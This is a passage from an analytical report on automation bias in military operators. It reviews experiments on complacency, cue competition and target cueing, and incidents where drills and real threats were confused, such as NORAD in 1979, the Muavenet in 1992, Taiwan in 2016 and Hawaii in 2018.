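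Participants may also have neglected the gauges partly because of their instructions. The experimenters told them to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were now automated, although they also warned them that the automated routine was imperfect and needed supervision. But both groups heard the same instructions, so these can't explain why one group neglected the gauges more. The groups also did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so neither had shifted its effort from those tasks to the gauges.

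When Parasuraman and colleagues ran the 1993 simulation with the gauges as the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. Patriot operators are therefore most likely to become complacent in this way when several tracks appear at once and the battalion is calling on the radio.

### Long watches and first failures

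During quiet periods, people who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes. Most of this vigilance decrement usually comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes. It occurs even without automation, and it can affect operators who don't trust the machine at all. The 1993 sessions lasted only half an hour each, so good detection by people with nothing else to do doesn't show that a crew would still detect failures six hours into a watch. Fatigue also doesn't always make people rely on a machine more. In long simulated drone missions, operators have followed a target-recognition aid less often as time went on.

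A crew whose training contained no failures meets its first one in the field, possibly hours into a watch. The first-failure effect is the tendency to handle a system's first failure worse than later ones. At that point the operator's trust is at its highest, and the operator has never practised recognising a wrong output or taking over. The effect is hard to measure because each participant can have only one first failure. Experiments with dozens of failures per person mostly measure responses to the later ones.

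One experiment with simulated engagements fairly closely reproduces the sequence of perfect training followed by imperfect use. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 adults a map with three enemy units and several friendly ones. Participants had ten seconds to choose the most dangerous enemy and the artillery unit that should engage it. After 50 trials alone, they did 50 with an aid whose recommendations were always correct, then 200 in which one recommendation in five was wrong. They could click a button to see the distances each recommendation was based on.

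Participants chose correctly on about 83 per cent of trials when working alone, 94 per cent with the perfect aid and 89 per cent with the imperfect one. They did worse when the imperfect aid was wrong than when it was right. If they did as well on its correct recommendations as with the perfect aid, they got roughly 69 per cent right when it was wrong, well below the 83 per cent they managed alone.

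The researchers had chosen two groups of participants with different variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry. One group checked recommendations more often and did better when the aid was wrong. Single-gene explanations of complex behaviour have often failed to hold up in later research, so the genetic claim needs caution. The difference in checking is easier to accept, and it means the same training can leave some people much more vulnerable to the aid's errors than others. Every group completed the 50 trials in which the aid was always right, so the experiment can't show how much harm those trials did.

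A failure that sets off no warning is harder to catch. Tan et al. call this silent reliability degradation, and the operator must infer it from occasional errors while carrying on with the job. Suppose interference cuts the accuracy of a computer's labels from 98 to 90 per cent. Even an operator who learned the truth about every track would have a 35 per cent chance of seeing no error in the next ten. If the operator learned the truth about only one track in ten, the first visible error would come after about 100 tracks on average.

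### False alarms and misses

An operator can trust a system's alerts without trusting that no alert means no threat. Researchers call it compliance when an operator acts on an alert, and reliance when the operator treats the absence of an alert as an all-clear. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) measured both with a baggage-screening aid. Compliance was how often people reported a weapon when the aid signalled one, and reliance was how often they passed a bag when it signalled none.

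False alarms mainly reduce compliance. An operator who has answered many false alerts will respond to the next one slowly or ignore it. Misses mainly reduce reliance, because an operator who has found an attacker the system missed will go back to watching the raw data. This takes attention from other tasks but restores the checking that automation bias removes. The two effects overlap somewhat, since an operator who has dealt with many false alarms may well come to doubt everything the system reports.

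The right levels of compliance and reliance depend on the threat rate. In the previous section's example, the computer's hostile labels were right 95 per cent of the time in training but only about one time in six in the field. Its harmless labels were wrong one time in 20 in training but only about one time in 1,900 in the field. The crew should become far more sceptical of hostile labels and slightly less worried about harmless ones. A crew that learned a single figure for the computer's reliability will misjudge both kinds of label.

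When automation never fails in training, crews see neither false alarms nor misses, so they learn to trust it fully both when it gives an alert (compliance) and when it doesn't (reliance). If the first errors they meet later are a run of false hostile labels, they may stop believing correct ones. If the first error is a missed attacker, they may learn of it only when the missile hits.

### When the aid explains itself

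One proposed remedy is to have the automation show the reasons for its recommendations, so that an operator can judge them without checking everything. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017). Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for targets. When an event threatened the route, a software agent recommended either staying on course or rerouting, and some of its recommendations were wrong. Different groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning.

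In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they could see the agent's reasoning. When they were also given information they found ambiguous, they accepted more wrong recommendations, and both their performance and the accuracy of their trust suffered. Operators may find it easiest to agree when an explanation is hard to interpret.

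In the second experiment, participants had information about both the current route and the alternative. The agent's reasoning then made little difference to how often they accepted bad advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation seems to help most when the operator has no other way to judge the recommendation, but it is a weak safeguard then because the operator has nothing to compare it with. Wright and colleagues call accepting wrong advice complacent behaviour, but this report calls it a commission error, which people can make even after checking carefully.

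Operators can also come to understand a system that does not explain its actions. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed experienced railway signallers in four British control centres, each for 90 minutes, and asked them how far they trusted the software that sets routes for trains. Laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most to trust, but the strongest factor among the signallers was how well they understood the software. It does not show which route it will set next, and they had learned to predict this from experience.

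The difference may arise partly because railway software has to be highly reliable, so its reliability varies less and has less effect on people's trust. Signallers also see the results of the software's decisions, such as a train delayed by a badly chosen route. They can, and often do, step in on one stretch of track while the software runs the rest. Missile crews get few such chances to learn how their computer behaves.

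### Are experts affected too?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that expertise, practice and instruction do not reliably remove the problem. This claim combines several ideas, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Experimenters warned participants in the 1992 gauge experiment, the 2012 engagement task and Skitka's simplified cockpit that the automation was imperfect, but people in all three still missed failures or followed bad advice. None of these experiments had an unwarned group, so the warnings may have reduced errors without eliminating them. Another experiment in the 1992 report automated one task at a time and included small automation faults that participants had to note and report later. They reported half the faults in the joystick task and a quarter of those in fuel management, though they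 may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them.

In the gauge experiment, two hours of practice with a constant routine did not prevent complacency, but two hours with a varying routine largely did. The content of practice seems to matter more than its length, though laboratory studies have tested only a narrow range of durations. Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared "short" and "long" automation training in 120 non-pilots, and the long version took an hour. Crews may train for months, so these experiments can't show what extended practice with realistic failures would achieve. Trainers have tried deliberately adding failures to training as one remedy.

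There is less evidence about experts. The airline pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message are the most vivid case, but that was a single simulated event. In a larger comparison, Chavaillaz and colleagues had 30 certified baggage screeners and 31 students look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Half of each group had an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. The screeners rated the aid as no more trustworthy than the students did, yet they agreed with it more often, both when it signalled a weapon and when it did not. The aid improved the students' performance but not the screeners'.

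These results don't show that experts are more prone to automation bias, because a skilled screener who ignored the aid would also score high on both compliance and reliance. The aid never missed a weapon, so its all-clears were always correct, and such a screener would agree with it on most bags simply by being right. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm decisions they had already made. To show automation bias, an experiment would have to look at cases where the aid was wrong and the expert alone would have been right.

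Being skilled at a task is also different from knowing when its automation fails. A screener may be excellent at finding knives but know little about what makes the software fail. Patriot operators could be skilled at air defence and at operating the console but not know which aircraft their computer tends to mislabel. They would learn this only by seeing the computer make mistakes or by hearing about them from someone else.

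### When the system fails early

Trust can also fall too low. In the ship experiments, some students began with an aid that was right only 55 per cent of the time, which then improved to 95 per cent without notice. Their estimates of its accuracy lagged behind, so they underrated the improved aid. The delta rule implies that this effect should be temporary. With the learning rate of 0.1 used earlier, a gap of 40 points between the estimate and the truth would shrink to about 5 after twenty outputs. The students' actual estimates moved towards the true accuracy but did not fully catch up.

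Balfe and colleagues summarise older findings that small errors can reduce trust a great deal even when they do no damage, and that people who start with high expectations of automation lose the most trust when it fails. A crew trained on automation that never fails may therefore swing from overtrust to undertrust at the first visible mistake. This is an inference, because the finding was about people already inclined to trust machines, not people trained to expect perfection. Operators who are told why a system might err tend to keep trusting and using it after it does.

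Recovery also depends on seeing the system succeed. Hutchinson's students saw every recommendation and the correct answer, even when they had rejected the aid's advice. An operator who switches an aid off no longer sees how it performs and has no reason to change their mind. The complacent participants in the gauge experiment, by contrast, missed the failures because they were not looking.

Undertrust is most dangerous for an air-defence crew when it faces ballistic missiles, because they are so fast. A crew that had stopped trusting its computer after it wrongly labelled several aircraft as hostile might keep the weapon in semi-automatic mode, or spend the available seconds checking a correct label.

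## How simulated threat cues change what operators look at

A training simulator whose labels are never wrong also affects which evidence operators learn to use. If a target box appears around every attacker in training and around nothing else, a trainee can score full marks by looking for boxes, and may finish the course knowing little about how an attacker looks on radar or sonar, or to the naked eye. Psychologists call this cue competition. When several signs predict the same event, people who already rely on one learn little from the others. Here, the other signs are the raw evidence an operator could judge without the computer's marker, such as a track's speed and route or the shadow an object casts on a sonar image.

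### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

The psychologist Leon Kamin demonstrated cue competition with rats in the 1960s. He taught them that a noise came before an electric shock, then presented the noise and a light together before the shock. These rats learned very little about the light, although rats without the earlier training learned to fear it. The trained rats already expected the shock when they heard the noise, so the light gave them no new information about it.

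In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains this result:

change in V = k(L − sum of V)

V is the strength of the learned link between a cue and an outcome, here a sign and a hostile track. L is the most a trainee can learn, k is a learning rate, and the sum covers every cue present on that occasion. The bracket is the error, the part of the outcome the trainee did not expect. With one cue, this is the delta rule from the previous section. When several cues are present, they share the same error, so once one cue has removed it, the others gain no strength.

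With k = 0.2 and L = 1, the first hostile track raises the V of the raw evidence by 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 for a trainee who has no prior learning and sees only that evidence. For a trainee who has already learned to rely on the target box (V = 0.9), seeing the box and the raw evidence together raises the V of the raw evidence by 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02, a tenth as much.

More practice hardly helps the second trainee. Each track strengthens the box and the raw evidence equally, so they split the remaining 0.1 and the strength of the raw evidence never exceeds 0.05. The table gives this strength for three training set-ups.

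| How the trainee meets the raw evidence | After 1 hostile track | After 10 | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| With a box that is also new | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With a box that already carries 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The middle row assumes that people learn equally fast about both cues. If the box is more eye-catching, with a k of 0.4 against 0.1 for the raw evidence, the raw evidence ends up at 0.2 instead of 0.5.

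Trainees learn more from the raw evidence when the box is sometimes wrong. Suppose a trainee discovers that the box has appeared around a harmless track. L is 0 for that track, so the box's value changes by 0.2 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.18 and drops to 0.72. On the next hostile track, the value of the raw evidence rises by 0.056, nearly three times as much as it would have risen before the mistake. An instructor can also remove the box during practice, so that the trainee has only the raw evidence to learn from.

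Applying the Rescorla-Wagner rule to weapon crews is an inference. Rescorla and Wagner built it to explain conditioning, largely in animals, and it doesn't account for reasoning or instruction. An instructor who explains why a track is hostile can teach operators what they would have missed by trial and error. The rule is most plausible for habits that nobody talks about, such as where an operator looks first. The target-cueing experiments described below don't test the rule either, because they measured what people noticed while a cue was in view, and cue competition concerns what people know once the cue is gone.

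### Cleaner signs than the real ones

Relying on a threat cue does no harm if the cue works just as well in the field. But simulated cues can easily be cleaner than real ones, because the scenario designer has to add noise deliberately.

| In a simplified trainer | In the field | What a trainee may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every track is a real object, with no clutter around it | Interference and equipment faults produce false tracks | A symbol means that something is there |
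| Friendly aircraft always answer the IFF query | Transponders and the equipment that queries them fail | No reply means hostile |
| Attackers fly textbook profiles | Attackers vary, and friendly jets also fly fast or stray off route | Speed and direction settle the matter |
| Symbols and tones appear only when something is about to happen | Alerts come and go without an attack | An alert means that the attack has begun |

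Two of these differences played a part in real shootdowns. A false missile track led a Patriot crew to fire on the F-18 in 2003, and IFF failures preceded the US cruiser *Gettysburg*'s attack on another American jet in 2024.

In a scripted session, something nearly always follows the first symbol, because the scriptwriter had no reason to include a symbol that nothing follows. The trainee may therefore start working through the engagement steps at the first tone instead of asking what set it off.

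A trainer can be more realistic than this. For the sonar experiment mentioned earlier, Smith and colleagues inserted artificial targets into sea-floor recordings from practice missions, which also showed rocks, debris, fish traps and sunken ships. Their automated aid found targets and raised false alarms at about the same rates as equipment in service. Its markers were still more likely to be correct than they would be at sea, because the trainer contained far more targets.

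### Missing the nuclear device beside the tank

In the late 1990s, a University of Illinois group began research for the US Army on how markers on a helmet-mounted display change what a soldier notices. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports the earliest of these experiments, which tested eight civilians and eight Army personnel. Six of the Army personnel worked with the university's officer-training programme, and two were in the National Guard.

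Participants sat in a small room whose walls showed hilly terrain, and wore glasses that imitated a helmet display. In most trials the terrain hid a single camouflaged target, either a tank, a soldier or a land mine. An arrow on the display pointed to every tank and half the mines, but to none of the soldiers. Once the target came into view, the arrow became a reticle, like the marker in a gunsight. The arrow never pointed to a false target. Participants also had to watch a bar that grew across the display and press a button whenever it passed a mark.

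A nuclear device also appeared in one trial in ten, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to it. The experimenters had told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and had drawn it with more contrast than the other targets, so it should have been easy to see.

Participants took roughly 5 to 15 seconds to find a target, and they found mines much sooner when the mines had arrows. They eventually found nearly all the ordinary targets with or without arrows. But they reported the nuclear device only 53 per cent of the time when it lay near a tank with an arrow, compared with 72 per cent when it lay near a soldier without one. Performance on the bar was about the same with and without arrows, so the arrows had not simply left people with less attention for everything else.

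Yeh and her colleagues concluded that the cue drew attention away from the rest of the scene, an effect they called cognitive tunnelling. A simpler explanation is that the arrow may simply have shortened the search, leaving less time to notice anything else. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object, so someone who reported the tank had no further chance to see the device. The response times fit this explanation. When participants reported the device beside a tank, they did so slightly sooner than they reported tanks alone, as if they were reporting whichever object they saw first. Radiologists and other searchers also tend to stop looking once they have found something, an effect known as satisfaction of search.

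Either explanation would worry an air-defence commander, since a crew busy engaging a marked track has less time to notice an unmarked one. The design has a more important flaw, because it always placed the device beside a tank when an arrow was nearby and beside a soldier when there was no arrow. If tanks are easier to spot than soldiers, participants would have reported more tanks before seeing the device even without arrows. Mines appeared both with and without arrows, so placing the device beside mines would have allowed a fair comparison, but the device never appeared beside a mine. The arrow's effect may therefore be smaller than the 19-point gap.

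Army personnel found targets no better than civilians did, and the arrows changed both groups' behaviour in much the same way. With eight people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference. Army personnel were better at recalling where the targets had been. Civilians tended to memorise positions, such as the far left of the left wall, while Army personnel remembered terrain, such as a tank on a hill. Army training had evidently affected what they looked at, but there was no sign that it made them less likely to miss the device.

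Participants also found more of the devices beside soldiers when the symbols were attached to the scene than when they stayed at fixed places on the display. In the attached version, which half the participants used, the reticle sat directly over the target and the compass scale lay along the real horizon. The difference for devices beside tanks was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

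Participants told friend from foe by whether a tank or soldier faced left or right, and they did so less accurately when the symbols were attached to the scene, with the reticle over the target. Army personnel were also about 0.6 seconds slower. Yeh and her colleagues were unsure of the cause, though they had pointed out that a reticle can cover the markings that identify a target. A reticle that helps a weapon crew find a target could therefore make it harder for them to decide whether to shoot.

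### What the later cueing experiments added

The marked target in these experiments was always real. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) varied the reliability of the cue while 16 military personnel searched for camouflaged targets and matched the terrain to a map. They also varied the detail of the scene, and only half the participants steered their own way through it. In her doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) reports that cueing again helped people find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. How much attention it drew away depended on the cue's reliability.

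The group also compared helmet displays with handheld ones. A helmet display saves the soldier from glancing down at a screen but adds clutter in front of the scene. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared the two in two experiments, the first of which varied how accurately the cue marked the target's position. Across the group's work, cues on the helmet generally did better than the same cues on a screen below eye level, but the overlaid symbols made small unmarked targets harder to detect. In an earlier follow-up to the 1998 experiment, cueing impaired detection of unexpected targets less when participants used a handheld display.

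These findings apply only loosely to a missile console. A Patriot operator has no outside scene behind the symbols, so a marker can't cover the real aircraft. It can still cover or crowd out other symbols, and an alert on one track can draw the operator's eyes away from the rest. The Illinois participants also searched for hidden objects, which air-defence crews rarely do.

### Automatic cueing in undersea threat detection

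Smith and colleagues' sonar experiment tested people trained for the job, using a cueing aid that made mistakes. They recruited 41 serving personnel but excluded five because they could not confirm that those five had stayed awake. The remaining 36 did four sessions over about 24 hours, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., around 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each participant searched without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three.

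In each session, the operators had up to three hours to scroll through a long sonar image containing ten targets. Five were of the main type they were looking for, and five were of two other types they also looked for. The aid drew a dashed circle around objects that might be of the main type. The operator clicked to accept or reject each circle, then labelled the object and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The operators also rated their trust in the aid after each session that included it.

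| Average per operator | No aid, rested | Aid, rested | Aid, around 1 a.m. | Aid, 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Wrong circles accepted | no circles | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct circles rejected | no circles | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | no aid | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |
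| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |

The aid did not help rested operators find more targets. They may have taken a little longer with it because they had to make a decision about each circle, but the evidence for this was weak. The scoring could have hidden a small benefit, because a target with a correct circle counted as found only if the operator had also accepted the circle. This made the test stricter with the aid than without it. With five main targets per session, a single miss also lowered an operator's score by 20 points.

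Operators accepted about a quarter of the wrong circles, which is a commission error. The students in Skitka's cockpit followed 65 per cent of wrong directives, but they had ten seconds and a joystick to hold steady, while the sonar operators could zoom in on an object and measure it. Some of the sonar errors may have had nothing to do with the aid. The false-alarm rate was 82 per cent with the circles and 80 per cent without them, so operators may have accepted wrong circles around objects that would have fooled them anyway. (Those rates look alarming because they leave out all the harmless features that operators correctly scrolled past.)

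After a night without sleep, the operators trusted the aid less, but they still found as many targets and accepted about as many of the aid's circles, right or wrong. A trust questionnaire would again have been a poor guide to their behaviour. Their confidence in correct detections stayed at about 3.6, but their confidence in false alarms rose, so high confidence became a weaker sign that an operator was right. The navy uses these confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat.

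Fatigue is the most likely cause of the change in confidence, but operators were also using the aid repeatedly over the same period. No operator worked without the aid at night, so the steady detection rate does not prove that the aid protected them. The researchers instead credit experience and practice, because operators in their previous study had kept up their performance overnight without an aid.

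The results don't show whether the circles drew attention away from other threats, as the arrows seemed to do in Illinois. The aid circled only the main type of target, and the hit rate counted only that type, so an operator who found every circled object and scrolled past the other five targets could have had a perfect hit rate.

### When a cue is worth having

Cueing helps most when targets are hard to see, time is short and nearly all the threats are of a kind that the system marks. Ballistic missiles fit this description well, since they leave a crew only seconds to respond. In the Illinois experiment, participants could search for as long as they liked, so the arrows saved time but hardly changed how many ordinary targets they found. With a time limit, the arrows would also have helped them find more targets.

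Cueing does more harm when the system doesn't mark the dangerous object. Suppose the Illinois figures are right and every ordinary target has an arrow. In 100 searches, 90 contain only an ordinary target, and people find each of those sooner with the arrow. The other 10 also contain a device, and the arrow causes about 1.9 additional misses. The arrow is worth having unless missing a device is more than about 47 times as bad as finding one ordinary target late. If a device appeared only once in 1,000 searches, that threshold would be over 5,000 times, although people might also miss the device more often as it became rarer. Missing a nuclear weapon could easily be that bad, but missing most other unexpected objects on a radar screen would not be.

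Markers also do more harm than good when the hard part is identifying the target. A marker shows an operator where to look, but near an airliner route the operator usually knows that already and needs evidence about what the track is. The Illinois participants became worse at judging that evidence when the reticle lay over the target. A precise marker can also do more harm than a less precise one on the rare occasions when it is wrong, because it leaves the operator with less doubt about where to look.

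The benefit of a cue also depends on who is using it. The trained sonar operators gained no measurable benefit from their cue, and in the baggage-screening experiment the aid helped students but not professional screeners. People who can already read the raw evidence have less use for a cue. Beginners probably gain the most from one during a session, but if the Rescorla-Wagner rule applies to them, it also holds back their learning.

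## When simulated and real threats are confused

Operators sometimes misjudge whether a threat is simulated at all, which is a more basic mistake than learning the wrong signs from simulated cues. This can happen in embedded training, where practice and real tracks can appear on the same display, and in exercises at sea, where friendly ships play the enemy within range of loaded weapons.

Operators may mistake a simulated threat or an exercise order for a real one, or they may handle a live weapon as if it were in training mode. The second mistake is an example of mode confusion, the belief that a system is in one mode when it is in another. An operator could also dismiss a real attack as part of a drill, although none of the incidents below ended that way.

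### How the confusion arises

Crews usually mistake a drill for a real threat because information is missing or misleading. Test data may reach a live screen without a label, or an officer may use a phrase that the crew has learned to associate with real firing. Crew members who arrive late may not hear that a drill is on.

When operators mistake a live weapon for a trainer, the confusion usually starts with the controls. If the steps are the same in practice and in combat, the only difference is a mode setting or a disconnected plug, and an operator who forgets to check it may get no other warning.

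Labelling drills more reliably reduces the number that can be mistaken for real engagements, but it also gives the crew more reason to assume that an unlabelled call is real. Suppose a crew has 200 drills for every real engagement, and instructors forget to label one drill in 100. The crew then gets two unlabelled drills for every real call, so an unlabelled call is still more likely to be a drill. If instructors forget only one drill in 1,000, an unlabelled call is five times as likely to be real as to be a drill. Requiring a label for real engagements as well would help, because a call with neither label should then prompt the crew to ask which it is.

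### Test data on live warning displays, 1979

On 9 November 1979, staff at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that warns of missile attack, saw signs of a mass raid on their displays. Test scenario data had accidentally entered the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency.

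Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo forwarded by William Odom, a White House military aide (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the data was false, so they began the alert procedures for a mass attack. The same warning went automatically to other command centres, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers.

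Those two centres also received data straight from the warning sensors. In less than a minute, officers there noticed things that did not fit a real attack. The launch-detection satellites and the radars were working normally and showed nothing. Officers from the command centres held an emergency conference and judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the data appeared. The two figures may have different end points.

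Ten fighters had already taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. So had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. He concluded that the system had worked as designed, though he had an interest in saying so. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same false warning could have been more dangerous during a crisis, or if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

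Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because a test of the computers was running software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow reached the live display. Investigators spent four months trying to find out how. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger (1980), reported that they could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

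NORAD had no safeguard separating testing from operations. It had earlier asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the incident, it banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and it spent $16 million on a test facility away from the command post.

Before the new facility could take over the testing, test data was mistaken for real data twice more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, the computer of a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data out as real. For the second test, every participant had 72 hours' notice, lights at NORAD showed that a test was under way, and users shared a voice line. The staff recognised both errors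 quickly, and no forces reacted. The warnings about the second test let people interpret the leaked data correctly, though they did not prevent the leak.

### The missiles fired at the Muavenet, 1992

Unlike the many people who had time to compare sources in the 1979 incident, the crew that fired on the Turkish destroyer *Muavenet* had only one source, a colleague who was himself mistaken. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* reconstructs the firing from the US Navy's Court of Inquiry.

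The American aircraft carrier *Saratoga* and the *Muavenet* were taking part in a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean, and a new phase was due to start at midnight on 2 October 1992. The *Muavenet*, about three miles away, was playing an enemy ship. During the evening, the officer in charge of the carrier's combat centre arranged a simulated attack with Sea Sparrow, a short-range missile for the carrier's own defence. He did not make sure everyone involved knew it was simulated.

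| Time | What happened | What it suggested to the two men at the missile mount |
|---|---|---|
| After 11.30 p.m. | A supervisor woke them and sent them to their stations | One first thought it was an exercise, but they had never had an unplanned missile drill at night |
| 11.45 p.m. | A lieutenant phoned and told them to find ships with the missile radar | His urgent tone made it seem real |
| 11.52 p.m. | A console operator in the combat centre assigned them three ships as targets | They had no way to identify the ships |
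| 11.54 p.m. | The console operator told them to "arm and tune" | Their training had linked this order only to real firing |
| Soon after | One asked, "Is this the real thing?" | The console operator replied that it was |
| About 11.55 p.m. | One went to arm the launcher and heard jets preparing to take off | The noise fitted a real attack |
| 12.04 a.m. | After a firing order from the combat centre, they launched two missiles | They believed they were firing at an enemy |

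The missiles hit the *Muavenet*'s bridge 17 seconds later. They killed five Turkish sailors, including the captain, and seriously injured 13 more. When the console operator reported the launch, the officers responded that it was all an exercise.

The console operator and the missile crew had learned that "arm and tune" meant real firing. The two officers who approved the request did not know what the phrase meant, and they never used the word "exercise" in their instructions to the operator. Nobody was at the console to brief him when he arrived, because the ship's own rules, contrary to higher orders, did not require anyone to staff it during normal wartime cruising. If he had been on watch all evening, he would have known about the exercise.

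The missile crew questioned the order, but the console operator was the only person in the combat centre they could speak to. He answered without consulting his officers, and did not ask them about the threat at any point in the roughly 15-minute firing sequence. The Court of Inquiry found no error by the man who pressed the button.

The Navy had no standard phrases for a missile engagement and no accepted checklist for practising one without firing, so each ship had to work these out for itself. The court thought that a required checklist would most likely have prevented the launch, even though the officers did not understand the words used. These gaps remained even though an inspector had rated the *Saratoga*'s combat centre the best of any carrier he had examined.

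The Navy quickly ordered crews to remove certain parts that Sea Sparrow needed to fire, though commanders could keep it working on ships that needed it for self-defence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Navy Restricts Missile System* (1992). The court recommended fixed checklists for firing and practice, shared wording taught in every relevant school, and controls that would let officers stop an engagement themselves. The Naval Safety Command reports that the Navy has since upgraded equipment and introduced standard checklists and terms, but that near misses continue, partly because people still relay orders between separate communication circuits.

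### Taiwan's accidental launch, 2016

On 1 July 2016, a sergeant in Taiwan's navy made the opposite mistake and practised on a live system. According to the Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, the corvette *Chin Chiang* was in port preparing for an annual readiness assessment when it fired a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile.

The crew had fitted two test simulators to the launchers in place of connections to real missiles. They also had firing connectors, small plugs that complete the launch circuit. Maintenance rules prohibited attaching a connector to a live missile during a test unless the test required it, in which case an officer or other supervisor had to be present and the system had to stay in test mode. The crew put two connectors on the simulators and two on live missiles. When a display panel failed, they removed all four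 connectors and left them in the radar room, where a sergeant found them and reattached them without supervision.

After repairing the panel, a chief petty officer told the sergeant to enter two simulated targets and keep the system ready for the examiners. The console was in combat mode. The chief then left the room to report the repair. The sergeant, who had slept about four hours, used the time to rehearse a launch. He selected an attack in which several missiles reach their targets together, and the system automatically chose missile 1, which was simulated, and missile 3, which was live.

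The missile flew out to sea and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing its captain and injuring three crew members, according to the Central News Agency's *Control Yuan passes motion to impeach officers for missile firing* (2018). The sergeant knew that the targets he saw were simulated and apparently believed that the launch would be too. Taiwan's defence ministry said that he had chosen the wrong simulation mode, the agency reported in *MND denies conspiracy theories regarding Navy missile fiasco* (2016). The Control Yuan's account does not establish whether he had misread the mode or forgotten the live connection.

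Two independent barriers should have stopped him. The maintenance rules required two people for the test, and they required training mode for checking the link between the controls and the missiles. The crew had bypassed both, and had also removed the physical barrier by connecting live missiles.

The connectors were on live missiles partly because of how the navy scored its ships. Until 2013, the assessment sheet specified a check with the simulator in training mode. Later versions dropped that wording, and by 2015 the only criterion was whether the system "including" the simulator passed a transmission test. Some crews took this to mean they should show the whole weapon ready to fire. Ten of the class's 12 ships drew two connectors for the assessments in 2014 and 2015, while the *Chin Chiang* and one other ship drew four or five. Examiners had passed both ships without correcting them.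 A weapons officer told investigators that his chief had said it had always been done this way.

Inspections had therefore taught the crew that a dangerous shortcut was acceptable. Many officers knew too little to correct it. Several told the Control Yuan that they did not know the weapons well and left them to the petty officers. The *Saratoga*'s officers had similar gaps in their knowledge, so its crew could not rely on them to catch errors either.

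Less than four weeks after the launch, the navy issued a drill for simulated Hsiung Feng III launches, which this class of ship had lacked for nearly six years. Under the drill, crews must not use the connectors without the simulators.

### The false alert in Hawaii, 2018

Hawaii's emergency agency, which runs a public warning system rather than a weapon, made the same kind of mistake as the *Saratoga*'s crew. During an exercise on 13 January 2018, a warning officer sent a message to phones and broadcasters across the state telling people to take shelter from an incoming missile and adding "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) records that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system.

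The FCC concluded that the officer had not heard or had not understood that the exercise was a test, and believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Next TV's *FCC* reported that the preliminary inquiry had left open whether the officer knew it was a drill and sent the alert by accident. The night and day shifts had misunderstood each other, and the officer's agency had no plan for withdrawing a false alert. The FCC described a requirement that two people approve tests and live alerts, and the agency also worked with its software supplier on technical safeguards.

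### Which cases involve trust in automation

Only the 1979 incident clearly tested people's trust in a computer's output. The operators' display was full of missiles, but they also had independent evidence and used it, which is the opposite of automation bias. They had plenty of practice with false indications. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counts 78 conferences during 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America. A Patriot crew that has trained on a computer that never fails would have neither that experience nor a separate feed from other sensors.

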